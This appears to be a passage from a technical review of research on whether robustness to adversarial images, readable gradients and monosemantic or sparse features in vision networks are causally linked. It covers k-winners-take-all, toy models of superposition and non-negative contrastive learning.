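All these experiments vary robustness and then examine readability. Their results are consistent with every robust network being readable but most readable networks being fragile. Adversarial training also changes many things about a network at once, and the loss of fragile patterns could make the network both robust and readable without either property causing the other. Testing whether readability improves robustness requires making networks readable by a method that involves no attacks and then attacking them.

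Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, did this for gradients. Their loss adds a second term to the usual classification loss. For every class *t*, it compares the gradient of the score for *t* with a target direction *g*(*x*, *t*) along which the picture should come to look more like that class:

loss = classification loss + *λ* · Σₜ ( 1 − cos( ∇ₓ*f*ₜ(*x*), *g*(*x*, *t*) ) ).

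The network is trained only on clean pictures. Nobody knows the right gradient for a photograph, so Ganz and colleagues tried substitute targets. The simple ones point from the picture towards an arbitrary member of the class, the class average, or the nearest member. The team also used a diffusion model, a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Subtracting its estimate for images in general from its estimate for images of class *t* gives a direction that adds what is specific to *t*.

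They then ran AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. The table gives accuracies for networks trained normally, networks trained with gradient targets from the diffusion model, and networks trained adversarially under either norm. The L2 budget is 0.5 throughout. The L∞ budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for STL, which has larger images but only 5,000 for training.

| Data and network | Training | Clean | L2 attack | L∞ attack |
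|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gradient targets | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 80.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| | Gradient targets | 85.8% | 61.0% | 22.1% |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 72.8% | 43.0% | 8.1% |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 62.2% | 42.8% | 24.6% |
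| STL, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 82.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | Gradient targets | 74.8% | 66.0% | 43.5% |
| | Adversarial, L2 | 55.0% | 46.0% | 23.3% |
| | Adversarial, L∞ | 54.9% | 46.3% | 28.3% |

On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Ganz and colleagues' method reached 29.3% accuracy under L2 attack, close to the 30.5% achieved by L2 adversarial training. Raising *λ* made the gradients look more meaningful and the network more robust. Adding the new term to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, raised its accuracy from 43.5% to 45.8% under L∞ attack and from 57.4% to 62.7% under L2 attack. Ganz and colleagues conclude that the connection between meaningful gradients and robustness runs in both directions.

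Making input gradients readable probably does improve robustness, but they are a special case because an attacker follows exactly these gradients. If the gradient for "cat" points towards real cats, the most efficient small change makes the picture slightly more like a cat, which is rarely enough to change the model's answer. Training on the gradient therefore comes close to training on the attack. Training the gradient to point towards the class average would also repair the model with the bold outline and the faint tint, by cutting the weight on the tint from 40 to about 0.06. The model would then barely use the tint, even though the tint's neuron was already perfectly monosemantic. The loss has no term for hidden neurons, so they could remain polysemantic while the gradients improved.

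It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from readability. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, aligning all gradients for a class with one arbitrary picture gave 46.6% accuracy under L2 attack, almost the same as the 47.3% for the class average. Yet an arbitrary picture poorly represents what people see in a class. Perhaps much of the gain comes from any broad, stable direction, and the rest from the diffusion model's own knowledge of images. On the vision transformer, the simple targets gave only 14% to 15%, so the source of the directions matters more there.

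### Two readings of the association

By 2022, researchers had linked robustness to readability in several ways, not only through gradients. They had found that penalties that make a classifier's saliency maps (pictures of how much each pixel matters to the answer) clearer tend to make the classifier harder to attack, and that adversarially trained networks tend to have clearer maps even without such penalties. Lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours, also seemed to improve both robustness and readability.

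One possible explanation is that all these methods are regularisers. They restrict what a network can learn, which tends to make it smoother, and therefore easier to read and harder to attack. The other is that the patterns that make networks fragile are mostly the same ones that make them unreadable, so a method that discourages one kind discourages the other. Both explanations predict the association between readability and robustness, so the association alone doesn't show which is right. The experiment with mislabelled pictures supports the second, because it shows that ordinary networks learn predictive patterns that people cannot see. That result is harder to explain if adversarial examples are only a sign of insufficient regularisation.

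The readings lead to different expectations about monosemanticity. If regularisation is responsible, training a network to have sparse, monosemantic features might make it somewhat more robust, roughly as any other constraint would. If shared patterns are responsible, robustness depends on whether the network stops using the fragile ones. Giving each fragile pattern its own neuron would make the network more monosemantic but leave it just as easy to attack.

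### Sparse coding as a filter

Other researchers tried sparsity as a defence because they expected it to filter out adversarial perturbations. Sparse coding represents an input with a few elements of a dictionary. It minimises the same sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty as SAE training, but it searches for the best code for each input, whereas an SAE computes the code in one step with a fixed encoder. In sparse coding, the weight given to one element therefore depends on how much of the input the others already represent. An adversarial perturbation usually consists of small changes across the whole image. If no dictionary element resembles it, representing it would increase the L1 penalty more than it would reduce the reconstruction error, so the code should leave it out.

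The competition can suppress interference. Suppose two elements of length one have a dot product of 0.5, the penalty constant *λ* is 0.3, and the input is the first element at strength 1. Projecting the input onto the two elements gives 1 and 0.5, and the 0.5 is pure interference. Sparse coding gives 0.85 and 0, because the first element already accounts for most of the input and leaves too little for the second to explain. An attacker pushing along the second element has to push by more than 0.1 to make it active.

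An attacker can get around this in two ways. The first is to push along the first element, which is already active, so no threshold stops the push from changing the code. Sparse coding can thus remove the interference but leave the features that are really present as exposed as before. The second way is to push a little harder along the second element. For pushes below 0.1, that element's reading and its gradient are both zero, so PGD has no gradient to follow towards the slightly larger push that would activate it. A test with PGD alone may therefore overestimate how much protection the code gives.

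### k-winners-take-all

In *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019) deliberately used this blindness as a defence. They replaced every ReLU in a network with the rule that TopK SAEs use, which keeps only the *k* largest activations across a whole layer, and set *k* to 10% or 20% of the layer. They said they aimed to make adversarial examples "evasive rather than eliminated", meaning harder to find but still present.

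The rule makes the output jump when it switches which neuron it keeps. Suppose a layer has two neurons with activations 1.00 and 0.99, the rule keeps only the larger, and the next layer multiplies the first neuron by 3 and the second by 6. The output is 3. An attacker wants to raise it above 5 and can change each activation by up to 0.1. The gradient is 3 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, so PGD raises the first to 1.10 and the output reaches only 3.3. Lowering the first to 0.98 would make the rule keep the second neuron and raise the output to 5.94, but the gradient points away from this small change.

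Xiao and colleagues prove that in a wide layer with random weights, such jumps are so dense that almost any small change to the input, other than rescaling, crosses one. Changes to the weights during training cross jumps much less often, which is why training still works. Reducing *k* from 20% to about 10% of the layer raised the measured robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, and reducing it further lowered both.

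Xiao and colleagues claimed that the new rule improved robust accuracy with every training method they tried. In their tests on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255), an ordinary ReLU network had 92.9% clean and 0% robust accuracy. With *k* at 10%, it had 89.3% and 13.1%, without adversarial training. The new rule raised robust accuracy from 43.6% to 50.7% when combined with adversarial training, and from 49.8% to 55.0% when combined with TRADES. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, it raised the adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 42.7% to 56.9%.

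The same results give reason to doubt the new network's robustness. Without adversarial training, and excluding the attack that took its examples from another network, the attacks left the ReLU network with 0% to 1.5% accuracy and the new network with 13% to 56%. When attacks with full access to a network differ that much, several of them must be failing to find adversarial examples that exist, and the strongest may be failing too.

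### What adaptive attacks left of it

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen defences that major conferences had recently accepted, including k-winners-take-all. Their attacks cut each defence's accuracy substantially below the published figure, and in most cases to the level of a comparable undefended network. Another of the thirteen also relied on sparsity, using a sparse Fourier transform, which describes a signal by a few of its frequencies.

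The apparent robustness of k-winners-take-all came from gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues point out that small changes to the input reshuffle which neurons are active, so the gradient carries no useful information. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a comparison of several defences, also attributes the apparent robustness to gradient masking. It reports that the attack that exposed the weakness used PGD with 400 steps and an averaging technique to estimate the gradient better.

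The example with two neurons shows why averaging helps. The attacker compares the outputs a little further away on both sides of a point instead of taking the slope at that point. Raising the first neuron by 0.05 gives an output of 3.15, and lowering it by 0.05 gives 5.94, so the attacker should lower it. The same idea works with thousands of inputs, but the attack is slower because the attacker has to average over many random nearby points.

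The combination with adversarial training failed for a further reason. Adversarial training depends on the attack it uses, because a network never learns to resist adversarial examples that PGD cannot find during training. Tramèr and colleagues list k-winners-take-all among the defences that illustrate this problem, and they found that adding many such defences to adversarial training made networks *less* robust than adversarial training alone did. The rise from 43.6% to 50.7% therefore cannot count as a gain on top of adversarial training.

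The field already knew about such problems. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had argued that every proposed defence needs an adaptive attack, built after the defence is complete. By 2020 nearly all papers proposing defences included an attack described as adaptive. But Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what the new one required. Their own attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers, and they argue that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated.

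Xiao and colleagues had considered the standard way to attack a network whose components lack useful gradients, which is to run the network unchanged but substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. They believed that their rule had no good approximation and that errors would accumulate from layer to layer. They had also checked whether attacks without access to the network did better than attacks with access, a common symptom of gradient masking, and found that they did not. Both arguments were reasonable, but the absence of a known symptom is weak evidence that gradients are not masked.

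### Judging a claimed gain

Accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on true robust accuracy. If one attack breaks half of the images and a second breaks the other half, accuracy is 50% under either attack alone but 0% if the attacker can choose between them for each image. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends using the best attack for each image. Most of the headline figures for k-winners-take-all instead give accuracy under the single attack that was most effective on average, which is a more lenient measure.

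Accuracy under an attack is only an upper limit on robustness, which is a problem for work on monosemantic features. Sparse components often have jumps or zero gradients, so the same PGD attack tends to be weaker against a sparse network than a dense one, making the sparse network look more robust even if it is not. A measured gain in robustness means little until someone has attacked the complete system, including the sparse component, with gradients that do not vanish at the threshold or with a search that needs no gradients. A measured loss is easier to believe, because gradient masking would have hidden some of it.

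The failure of k-winners-take-all is also weak evidence on whether sparse or monosemantic representations could make a network robust in some other way. The method's effect came from the jumps, and Xiao and colleagues did not claim that the surviving neurons stood for single concepts, or measure whether they did. Sparse coding with an L1 penalty normally has no such jumps, because its code changes continuously with the input. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the techniques they broke may well improve robustness, but that a strong adaptive attack would have to confirm this.

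## 2022: superposition offers a mechanism

By 2022, researchers had often found that robust networks were also easier to interpret, but they had only loose ideas about what inside a network might connect the two properties. "Toy Models of Superposition" (Elhage et al., 2022) proposed a specific mechanism. If features overlap, an attacker can change the value the network computes for one feature by slightly changing many others. A short section of the paper, which is mainly about interpretability, tests this idea in a network small enough to analyze by hand.

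### The toy model

The input *x* is a list of *M* numbers, one for each feature. Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so Elhage and colleagues invented some. They think of *x* as the activations of an imagined, much larger network in which every neuron has a single meaning. Each feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The network has to pass this list through a hidden layer with only *d* dimensions, fewer than *M*, and then rebuild it:

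*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Column *i* of *W*, written *w*ᵢ, is the direction that stores feature *i*. The same matrix, transposed, reads the features out again. Output *i* is therefore the projection of *h* onto *w*ᵢ plus a bias *b*ᵢ, with negative results set to zero. Training looks for the *W* and *b* that minimise the squared error

loss = Σ *I*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ − *x′*ᵢ)²,

averaged over many inputs. The constant *I*ᵢ is the importance of feature *i*, and if all features matter equally, this is ordinary squared error.

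The network can avoid overlap between features by representing *d* of them with one dimension each and dropping the rest, and it does this when inputs are dense.

### Why overlap pays when features are rare

Without the ReLU, overlap never pays. Drawing on earlier work on linear networks, Elhage and colleagues write the loss of the linear version roughly as

Σ *I*ᵢ(1 − ‖*w*ᵢ‖²)² + Σ *I*ⱼ(*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ)²,

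where the second sum runs over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*. The first sum shrinks when the network stores more features, and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear network, storing an extra feature in an overlapping direction always costs at least as much as it gains, so the network keeps the *d* most important features.

The ReLU changes the second sum. If only feature *i* is active, at strength 1, the interference cost becomes

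Σ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ⱼ · *w*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ)².

Two directions that point away from each other have a negative dot product, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the overlap causes no error when only one feature is active. Errors still occur when several features are active together, but this happens less often when each feature is rarer.

The simplest case is an antipodal pair, two features that share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The weights are 1 and −1, so *h* = *x*₁ − *x*₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*). If only the first feature is active, at 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0, both correct. If both are active at equal strength, they cancel and both outputs are 0. Shi and colleagues calculate the expected squared error for features that are either 0 or 1 and present with probability *p*. The error is *p* for a network that stores one feature and always outputs 0 for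 the other, and 2*p*² for the antipodal pair, which errs only when both features are present. For *p* = 0.05, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

Larger toy models also learn this arrangement. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions on increasingly sparse data. The number of stored features per dimension rose with plateaus at 1 and at 2, where the features had formed antipodal pairs. Other features formed triangles, tetrahedra and pentagons. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that the features a network retains under adversarial training cluster near the antipodal-pair arrangement.

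Some arrangements produce positive interference, which the ReLU alone does not remove. In a regular pentagon, which packs five features into two dimensions, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and have a dot product of 0.31. A feature active at 1 therefore produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its neighbours. A bias of −0.31 would reduce those readings to zero, but it would also lower the active feature's own reading from 1 to 0.69. Trained networks end up with a slight negative bias and slightly longer feature vectors to compensate. They learn this balance from the training data, so the bias is suited to the interference that rare features normally cause.

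### Adding up small interferences

Elhage and colleagues explain that without superposition, the weights from all inputs to the first output are (1, 0, 0, 0, …). With superposition, they look more like (1, *g*, −*g*, *g*, …) for some small number *g*. Each *g* does little harm by itself, but an attacker can use all of them at once by producing combinations of features that almost never occur in the training data.

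If 100 features are spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the directions of two typical features have a dot product of about 0.2 or −0.2. If the target feature's bias is −0.3 and the input is blank, switching on any one other feature at full strength raises the target's reading by about 0.2 at most, and the bias suppresses it.

With an L2 budget of 0.5, the attacker can change each of the 99 other features by 0.05, raising those that overlap positively with the target and lowering those that overlap negatively. Each change adds about 0.01 to the target's reading, and together they add 1.0. After the bias, the network's output for the target is 0.7, although the attacker did not change the target itself.

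This attack makes some inputs negative, which never happens in the training data. An attacker who could only raise features could use only the positive overlaps. If those are half of the total, raising 50 features by 0.07 each adds about 0.7 to the reading, still well past the bias.

Gorton and Lewis connect this weakness to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a sparse signal from a few measurements. Their claim that its guarantees hold under random conditions but not adversarial ones is a little too strong. Shi and colleagues describe guarantees that cover every sufficiently sparse input, provided that the directions are suitable and the decoder is more elaborate than a single ReLU layer. The attack above falls outside those guarantees because it makes 99 features nonzero at once, so the input is no longer sparse.

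### How far an attacker can move one output

Leaving out the ReLU and the bias makes it possible to calculate the worst case exactly. Output *j* is then *w*ⱼᵀ*Wx*, and a perturbation *δ* changes it by

*w*ⱼᵀ*Wδ* = (*W*ᵀ*w*ⱼ) · *δ*.

Among all perturbations of L2 size *ε*, the most effective one points along *W*ᵀ*w*ⱼ, and it moves the output by *ε*‖*W*ᵀ*w*ⱼ‖.

Suppose the network stores all *M* features as unit vectors spread evenly over the *d* dimensions. "Evenly" here means that

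*WW*ᵀ = (*M*/*d*) · *I*,

so that whichever direction one picks, the squared projections of all the features onto it add up to the same number. That number has to be *M*/*d*, because the squared lengths of the *M* unit vectors add up to *M*, shared equally among *d* dimensions. It follows that

‖*W*ᵀ*w*ⱼ‖² = *w*ⱼᵀ*WW*ᵀ*w*ⱼ = (*M*/*d*) · *w*ⱼᵀ*w*ⱼ = *M*/*d*,

and an attacker with budget *ε* can move one output by at most

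*ε* · √(*M*/*d*).

Without superposition, the limit is *ε*. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, it is √5 ≈ 2.24 times *ε*. For fur, wheels and water at 120 degrees on a flat page, the formula gives √1.5 ≈ 1.22 times *ε*. Direct calculation gives the same result, since the weights from the three inputs to the fur output are (1, −½, −½), a vector of length √1.5.

The even spread already meets Shi and colleagues' lower bound on total squared overlap, so any other arrangement of the directions increases the average squared shift. To get below *M*/*d*, a network must store fewer features or use more dimensions.

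The factor of 2.24 mixes two effects, because the best attack also changes the target feature itself. In a network without superposition this is the only effect, and one could say that the network is simply reporting the changed input correctly. If the attacker may not touch the target, the largest possible shift is

*ε* · √(*M*/*d* − 1),

which is 2*ε* for 100 features in 20 dimensions and zero without superposition. This version isolates the interference, and I'd argue that it is the better measure of what superposition adds.

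The analysis so far ignores the ReLU and the bias. Neither can enlarge the shift, so *ε*√(*M*/*d*) is still an upper limit with both included. The actual shift may be much smaller, because an inactive output stays at zero if an attack raises it by less than the bias subtracts.

### The 2022 experiment

Elhage and colleagues trained toy models at different levels of sparsity and attacked each one with an L2 budget of 10% of the average input size. They first searched for attacks by following gradients, as PGD does, but this worked badly with extremely sparse inputs because the output ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed no gradient back. This gradient masking would have made the models with the most superposition look more robust than they were.

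They therefore calculated the attacks from the weights. For each feature *i*, the linear analysis gives the best perturbation,

*δ* = *λ*(*W*ᵀ*W*)ᵢ / ‖(*W*ᵀ*W*)ᵢ‖₂,

where (*W*ᵀ*W*)ᵢ is the list of weights from all inputs to output *i*, and *λ* sets the size. They tried the attack for every feature and kept the one that harmed the model's performance most. Gorton and Lewis later pointed out that this is the strongest way to move a single output but may not be the strongest way to raise the squared error over all outputs. The original figures may therefore understate the vulnerability.

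As superposition formed, vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a model without superposition. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, ‖*W*‖²/*d*. The squared norm of *W* counts features here because a stored feature has a direction of length about 1 and a dropped feature has one of length about 0.

The mechanism predicts this, but the match does not confirm a particular formula. In the linear model with evenly spread features, the largest shift in one output grows with √(*M*/*d*), while the largest change in the whole output vector grows with *M*/*d*, and its square with (*M*/*d*)². The expected vulnerability curve depends on which of these one uses to measure harm, and the ReLU and bias distort all three.

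A more serious problem is that Elhage and colleagues changed the amount of superposition by changing the sparsity of the data, so models with more superposition were also solving a different task on different inputs. They warn, when discussing another toy model in the paper, that losses at different sparsity levels are not comparable for this reason. Sparser inputs are also smaller, so if the attack budget was 10% of the average input size in each model's own data, models trained on sparser data faced smaller attacks. Larger attacks would then not explain the rise in vulnerability, but some other effect of sparse data might. In 2025 Gorton and Lewis addressed this problem by also changing superposition through adversarial training while holding sparsity fixed.

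Elhage and colleagues also briefly tried adversarial training, which in principle should discourage features from overlapping. On ordinary sparse data, two overlapping features are rarely active together, so the overlap seldom causes errors. Under attack, overlapping features are active on every input. To reduce computation, they attacked one randomly chosen feature at a time with the calculated perturbation. This reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input, eight times the size they had used to measure vulnerability. They found this unsatisfying and moved on, suggesting that stronger attacks might work better. Bereska and colleagues later found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition in real networks.

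### From the toy model to real networks

Elhage and colleagues say they are "hesitant to speculate" about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. When they discuss which findings are likely to carry over to real networks, they include the link to adversarial examples but qualify it with "perhaps". The online version includes comments from researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind, OpenAI and elsewhere. Several report replicating the basic results, but none lists the adversarial experiment among the results they replicated. Gorton and Lewis later reproduced that experiment with 100 features and 20 hidden dimensions.

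Elhage and colleagues also acknowledge that some compelling theories of adversarial examples don't involve superposition. They cite *Adversarial Spheres* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), which studies classifiers that tell two concentric high-dimensional spheres apart. If such a classifier gets even a small fixed share of points wrong, a typical point lies very close to a misclassified one. This follows from the geometry of high-dimensional space, whatever features the classifier uses. Superposition also cannot explain the adversarial examples for Goodfellow and colleagues' classifier of handwritten 3s and 7s, because it had no hidden layer.

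Still, Elhage and colleagues sketch how someone might defend what they call a "superposition maximalist stance", in which superposition accounts for most of what researchers know about adversarial examples:

- Adversarial examples exist because stored features interfere. More training data would not necessarily help, since superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.
- Robust networks are less accurate because they have to give up superposition and so represent fewer features.
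- Robust networks are easier to interpret because their features overlap less.
- Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another because correlations in the data influence which features overlap, and both networks learn from similar data.

Researchers had already observed everything on this list by 2022, and it is easier to explain known facts than to predict new ones. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues also explain much of the same evidence. The last item comes closest to a new prediction, because it implies that one could work out an attack from the arrangement of a network's features. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) examined that idea for classifiers.

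In one respect, a real network may be harder to attack than the toy model, whose inputs are the features themselves, so the attacker can set all 99 of them independently. Someone attacking an image classifier can change only pixels. They would need a small change to the image that raises and lowers many hidden features in the right pattern, and whether one exists depends on the layers between the pixels and those features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the attacker can exploit interference at each layer, so that the errors accumulate. That could make real networks more vulnerable than the toy model, but an experiment with a single hidden layer cannot show it.

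### Interference and readable neurons

The mechanism implies that a network with less superposition should be less vulnerable, other things being equal, but not that monosemantic neurons protect a network. Elhage and colleagues' attack depends on the weights only through *W*ᵀ*W*, the overlaps between feature directions, and rotating the hidden layer leaves those unchanged. The hidden layer in the adversarial experiment had no activation function, so the earlier argument about rotated neurons applies to it in full. The threefold rise in vulnerability is therefore not direct evidence about monosemantic neurons.

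Elhage and colleagues also trained a variant with a ReLU on the hidden layer, which makes it meaningful to speak of neurons. In this variant, which had ten features and five neurons, superposition and polysemantic neurons appeared together. Each neuron represented one feature when features were active at least half of the time, but every neuron responded to several when features were active less than about 8% of the time. If all networks behaved like this, counting polysemantic neurons would be a reasonable way to estimate superposition, which helps explain why people treat the two as one property. However, both changed because the data became sparser, so the result does not show what would happen if someone made neurons respond to one feature each by other means.

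One way to reduce interference is to widen the hidden layer. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions would let the toy model keep all 100 features and lower the limit on the shift from 2.24*ε* to *ε*. Another way is to add an L1 penalty on the hidden activations. Elhage and colleagues report that this easily removes superposition in their toy models but results in a higher loss, because it in effect drops the less important features. A network made more robust this way would therefore represent fewer features.

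In their comment on the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer report a way of training and initialising toy models that makes the neurons monosemantic. They suggest that, at least in some limits, this may not reduce performance. Attacking these models and polysemantic ones trained on the same data would show whether monosemantic neurons improve robustness, provided that one also measured how much the models' features overlap.

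## 2024 to early 2025: monosemantic features tested against noise

Research on toy models had not shown how monosemantic features affect a network trained on photographs. Zhang and colleagues studied this in an October 2024 preprint, and a revised version appeared at ICLR 2025. People who think that monosemantic features make networks robust usually cite this paper.

### Two ways to make features monosemantic

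The baseline is a ResNet-18 trained with SimCLR, a standard contrastive learning method that needs no labels. SimCLR trains the network to produce similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and different outputs for other pictures. Similarity is a dot product, which stays the same if all outputs rotate together, so ordinary contrastive training does not favor lining concepts up with single neurons.

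Non-negative contrastive learning gives it one. Several of the same researchers had introduced the method in *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024), and it only adds a ReLU to the outputs before they are compared. Write *f*₊(*x*) for the output after the ReLU, *x*⁺ for the other version of the picture, and *x*ᵢ⁻ for *M* other pictures. The loss is the average of

−log [ exp(*f*₊(*x*) · *f*₊(*x*⁺)) / ( exp(*f*₊(*x*) · *f*₊(*x*⁺)) + (1/*M*) Σ exp(*f*₊(*x*) · *f*₊(*x*ᵢ⁻)) ) ].

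Non-negative numbers can't cancel, so the dot product of two pictures' activations is zero only if no neuron is active for both. To keep pictures apart, the network has to use different neurons for them. Consider an idealised case where the two versions of a picture are like independent draws from one hidden class, and there are as many neurons as classes. One of the best solutions then gives every class its own neuron. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for training with labels.

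In their other method, they leave the SimCLR network unchanged, train a TopK SAE on its outputs, and give the SAE's code to the classifier. Extra width, which could help a classifier by itself, doesn't seem to be the explanation here. SAE codes are often much wider than the activations they describe, but the appendix lists 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs for this encoder, with 256 elements active at a time. By comparison, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used 16,384 elements, with 16 active, on a ResNet-18 trained with the non-negative method.

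### Training on wrong labels

In the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its outputs, a procedure called linear probing. They replaced some of the training labels with random wrong ones, then tested the classifier on clean pictures with correct labels. These are the preprint's accuracies on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes:

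| Wrong labels | SimCLR | SimCLR with SAE | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 66.8% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
| 10% | 63.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 63.9% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 59.7% | 62.3% |
| 70% | 53.1% | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 45.9% | 48.1% |

With correct labels, the models perform almost equally well. With 90% wrong labels, the SAE adds 11.5 points and the non-negative network adds 13.7. The conference version reports nearly the same averages, with error bars of a few tenths of a point, so chance does not plausibly explain gaps this large.

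With 90% of the labels wrong, the experiment mostly tests overfitting. The errors are spread evenly over the 99 other classes, so each wrong class gets about 0.9% of the labels, and the right one, with 10%, is still 11 times as common as any of them. A classifier can therefore find the right answer by averaging over many pictures, but it learns the errors if it fits individual pictures.

On CIFAR-100 with 90% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 35.7% for SimCLR, 39.1% with the SAE and 44.9% for the non-negative network. The non-negative network did better with 10% of the labels wrong (53.9%) than with none wrong (52.8%), so differences of about one percentage point in these tables probably mean little.

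### Noisy pictures, unfamiliar pictures and few examples

The gains were much smaller when the pictures themselves changed. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on clean ImageNet-100 data and tested them on noisy pictures, sketches, pictures with altered textures, and pictures with common corruptions:

| Test pictures | SimCLR | SimCLR with SAE | Non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.2 | 58.8% | 59.0% | 61.4% |
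| Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.6 | 28.9% | 30.7% | 33.3% |
| Uniform noise, strength 0.6 | 60.7% | 61.1% | 61.9% |
| Sketches | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.2% |
| Altered textures | 16.5% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Corruptions | 31.7% | 32.5% | 33.6% |

The SAE always adds less than two points here, and the non-negative network adds between one and five. These results are more relevant because adversarial attacks also change the images. The large gains come from a test that leaves the test images unchanged.

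To test small training sets, the team fine-tuned the whole network with or without a ReLU before the classifier. With a tenth of the labelled images, the ReLU raised accuracy on new images from 49.2% to 52.9%. With all of them, it changed accuracy by half a percentage point. The ReLU also helped when some labels were wrong, raising accuracy from 15.3% to 28.3% at the highest noise rate.

With a tenth of the data, accuracy on the *training* pictures fell from 88.5% to 83.6%. We expect any useful regulariser to make a network fit its training data less closely and new data better. These results are therefore consistent with the idea that monosemantic training helps because it constrains the network, whether or not it matters that each feature has a single meaning.

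### What the purity score measures

The case for monosemanticity as the cause depends on how monosemanticity is measured. Zhang and colleagues use semantic consistency, the share of images activating a neuron that come from its most frequent class. On ImageNet-100, the average was 1.0% for SimCLR, 7.2% for the SAE and 12.3% for the non-negative network. The three rank in the same order under label noise, which Zhang and colleagues count as support for their claim.

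With 100 equally common classes, the lowest possible score is 1.0%. SimCLR outputs can be positive or negative and are almost never exactly zero, so if any nonzero value counts as active, every picture activates every neuron and the score is 1%. Even a neuron that responds strongly to boats and weakly to everything else would get this score. Sparsity raises the score even when a neuron represents nothing meaningful. A neuron that is active for ten pictures chosen at random scores at least 10%, because the most common class among them has at least one picture. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* largely avoids the first problem by counting only the pictures that activate a neuron most strongly.

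The best score, 12.3% for the non-negative network, is also low in absolute terms. A typical neuron in that network is active mostly for pictures outside its main class.

A more serious problem is that the neurons are scored on the same classes the classifier has to predict. If a neuron is active only for boathouses, the classifier needs very few correct labels to learn to use it. A high score therefore means that the network already largely separates the classes. A neuron for a concept that several classes share would score worse, but it would also help the classifier less. Good class separation would produce both the high scores and the tolerance of wrong labels, and the experiment cannot distinguish this from an effect of monosemanticity.

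Non-negative training may discourage neurons for shared concepts. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (2026) argues that features common to many pictures create a conflict in the training objective. If two unrelated pictures both activate a neuron for grass, their dot product rises, and no negative term can offset the increase. The paper's method raises semantic consistency by 142.1%.

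Zhang and colleagues offer some further evidence from the SimCLR network. After training with 90% of the labels wrong, the classifier did best on boathouses and worst on jeans. The neuron with the most weight for boathouses responded most strongly only to boathouses, while the one for jeans responded to several classes. Correctly classified pictures also tended to activate purer neurons. But pictures of boathouses may look more alike than pictures of jeans, which would make them easier for both the neuron and the classifier.

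### Rotating the features would not matter

The linear-probing results can't depend on each neuron having a single meaning, at least if ordinary gradient descent trains the classifier. Multiplying the non-negative network's features *h* by a random rotation *Q* will make nearly every neuron active for nearly every picture and reduce the purity score to about 1%.

Suppose we train one linear classifier on *h* and another on *Qh*, both from zero weights and with the usual weight decay. The second classifier's gradients are rotated in the same way, so its weights undo *Q* at every step, as the next layer did in the earlier two-neuron example. The two classifiers therefore agree on every picture, at every rate of label noise. Adam and other optimisers that scale each weight separately would break this exact match. Whatever helped the classifier must be something that rotation preserves, such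 as how tightly the pictures of one class cluster together. The ReLU may well have produced both that clustering and neurons with purer meanings.

A result in the appendix of the conference version supports the same conclusion. Contrastive networks end in a few extra layers, called the projector, which users normally discard after training. Zhang and colleagues take their features from after the projector because the non-negativity constraint applies there. When features were taken from before the projector and 90% of the labels were wrong, the two networks did about equally badly, scoring 9.7% for SimCLR and 9.8% for the non-negative version. They consider this reasonable because nothing makes the earlier features monosemantic.

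But the projector raised plain SimCLR from 9.7% to 34.4%, while the purity score stayed at its minimum. This gain of almost 25 points is about twice what the SAE or non-negative training then adds. Evidently, something other than monosemanticity can make a classifier much more tolerant of wrong labels.

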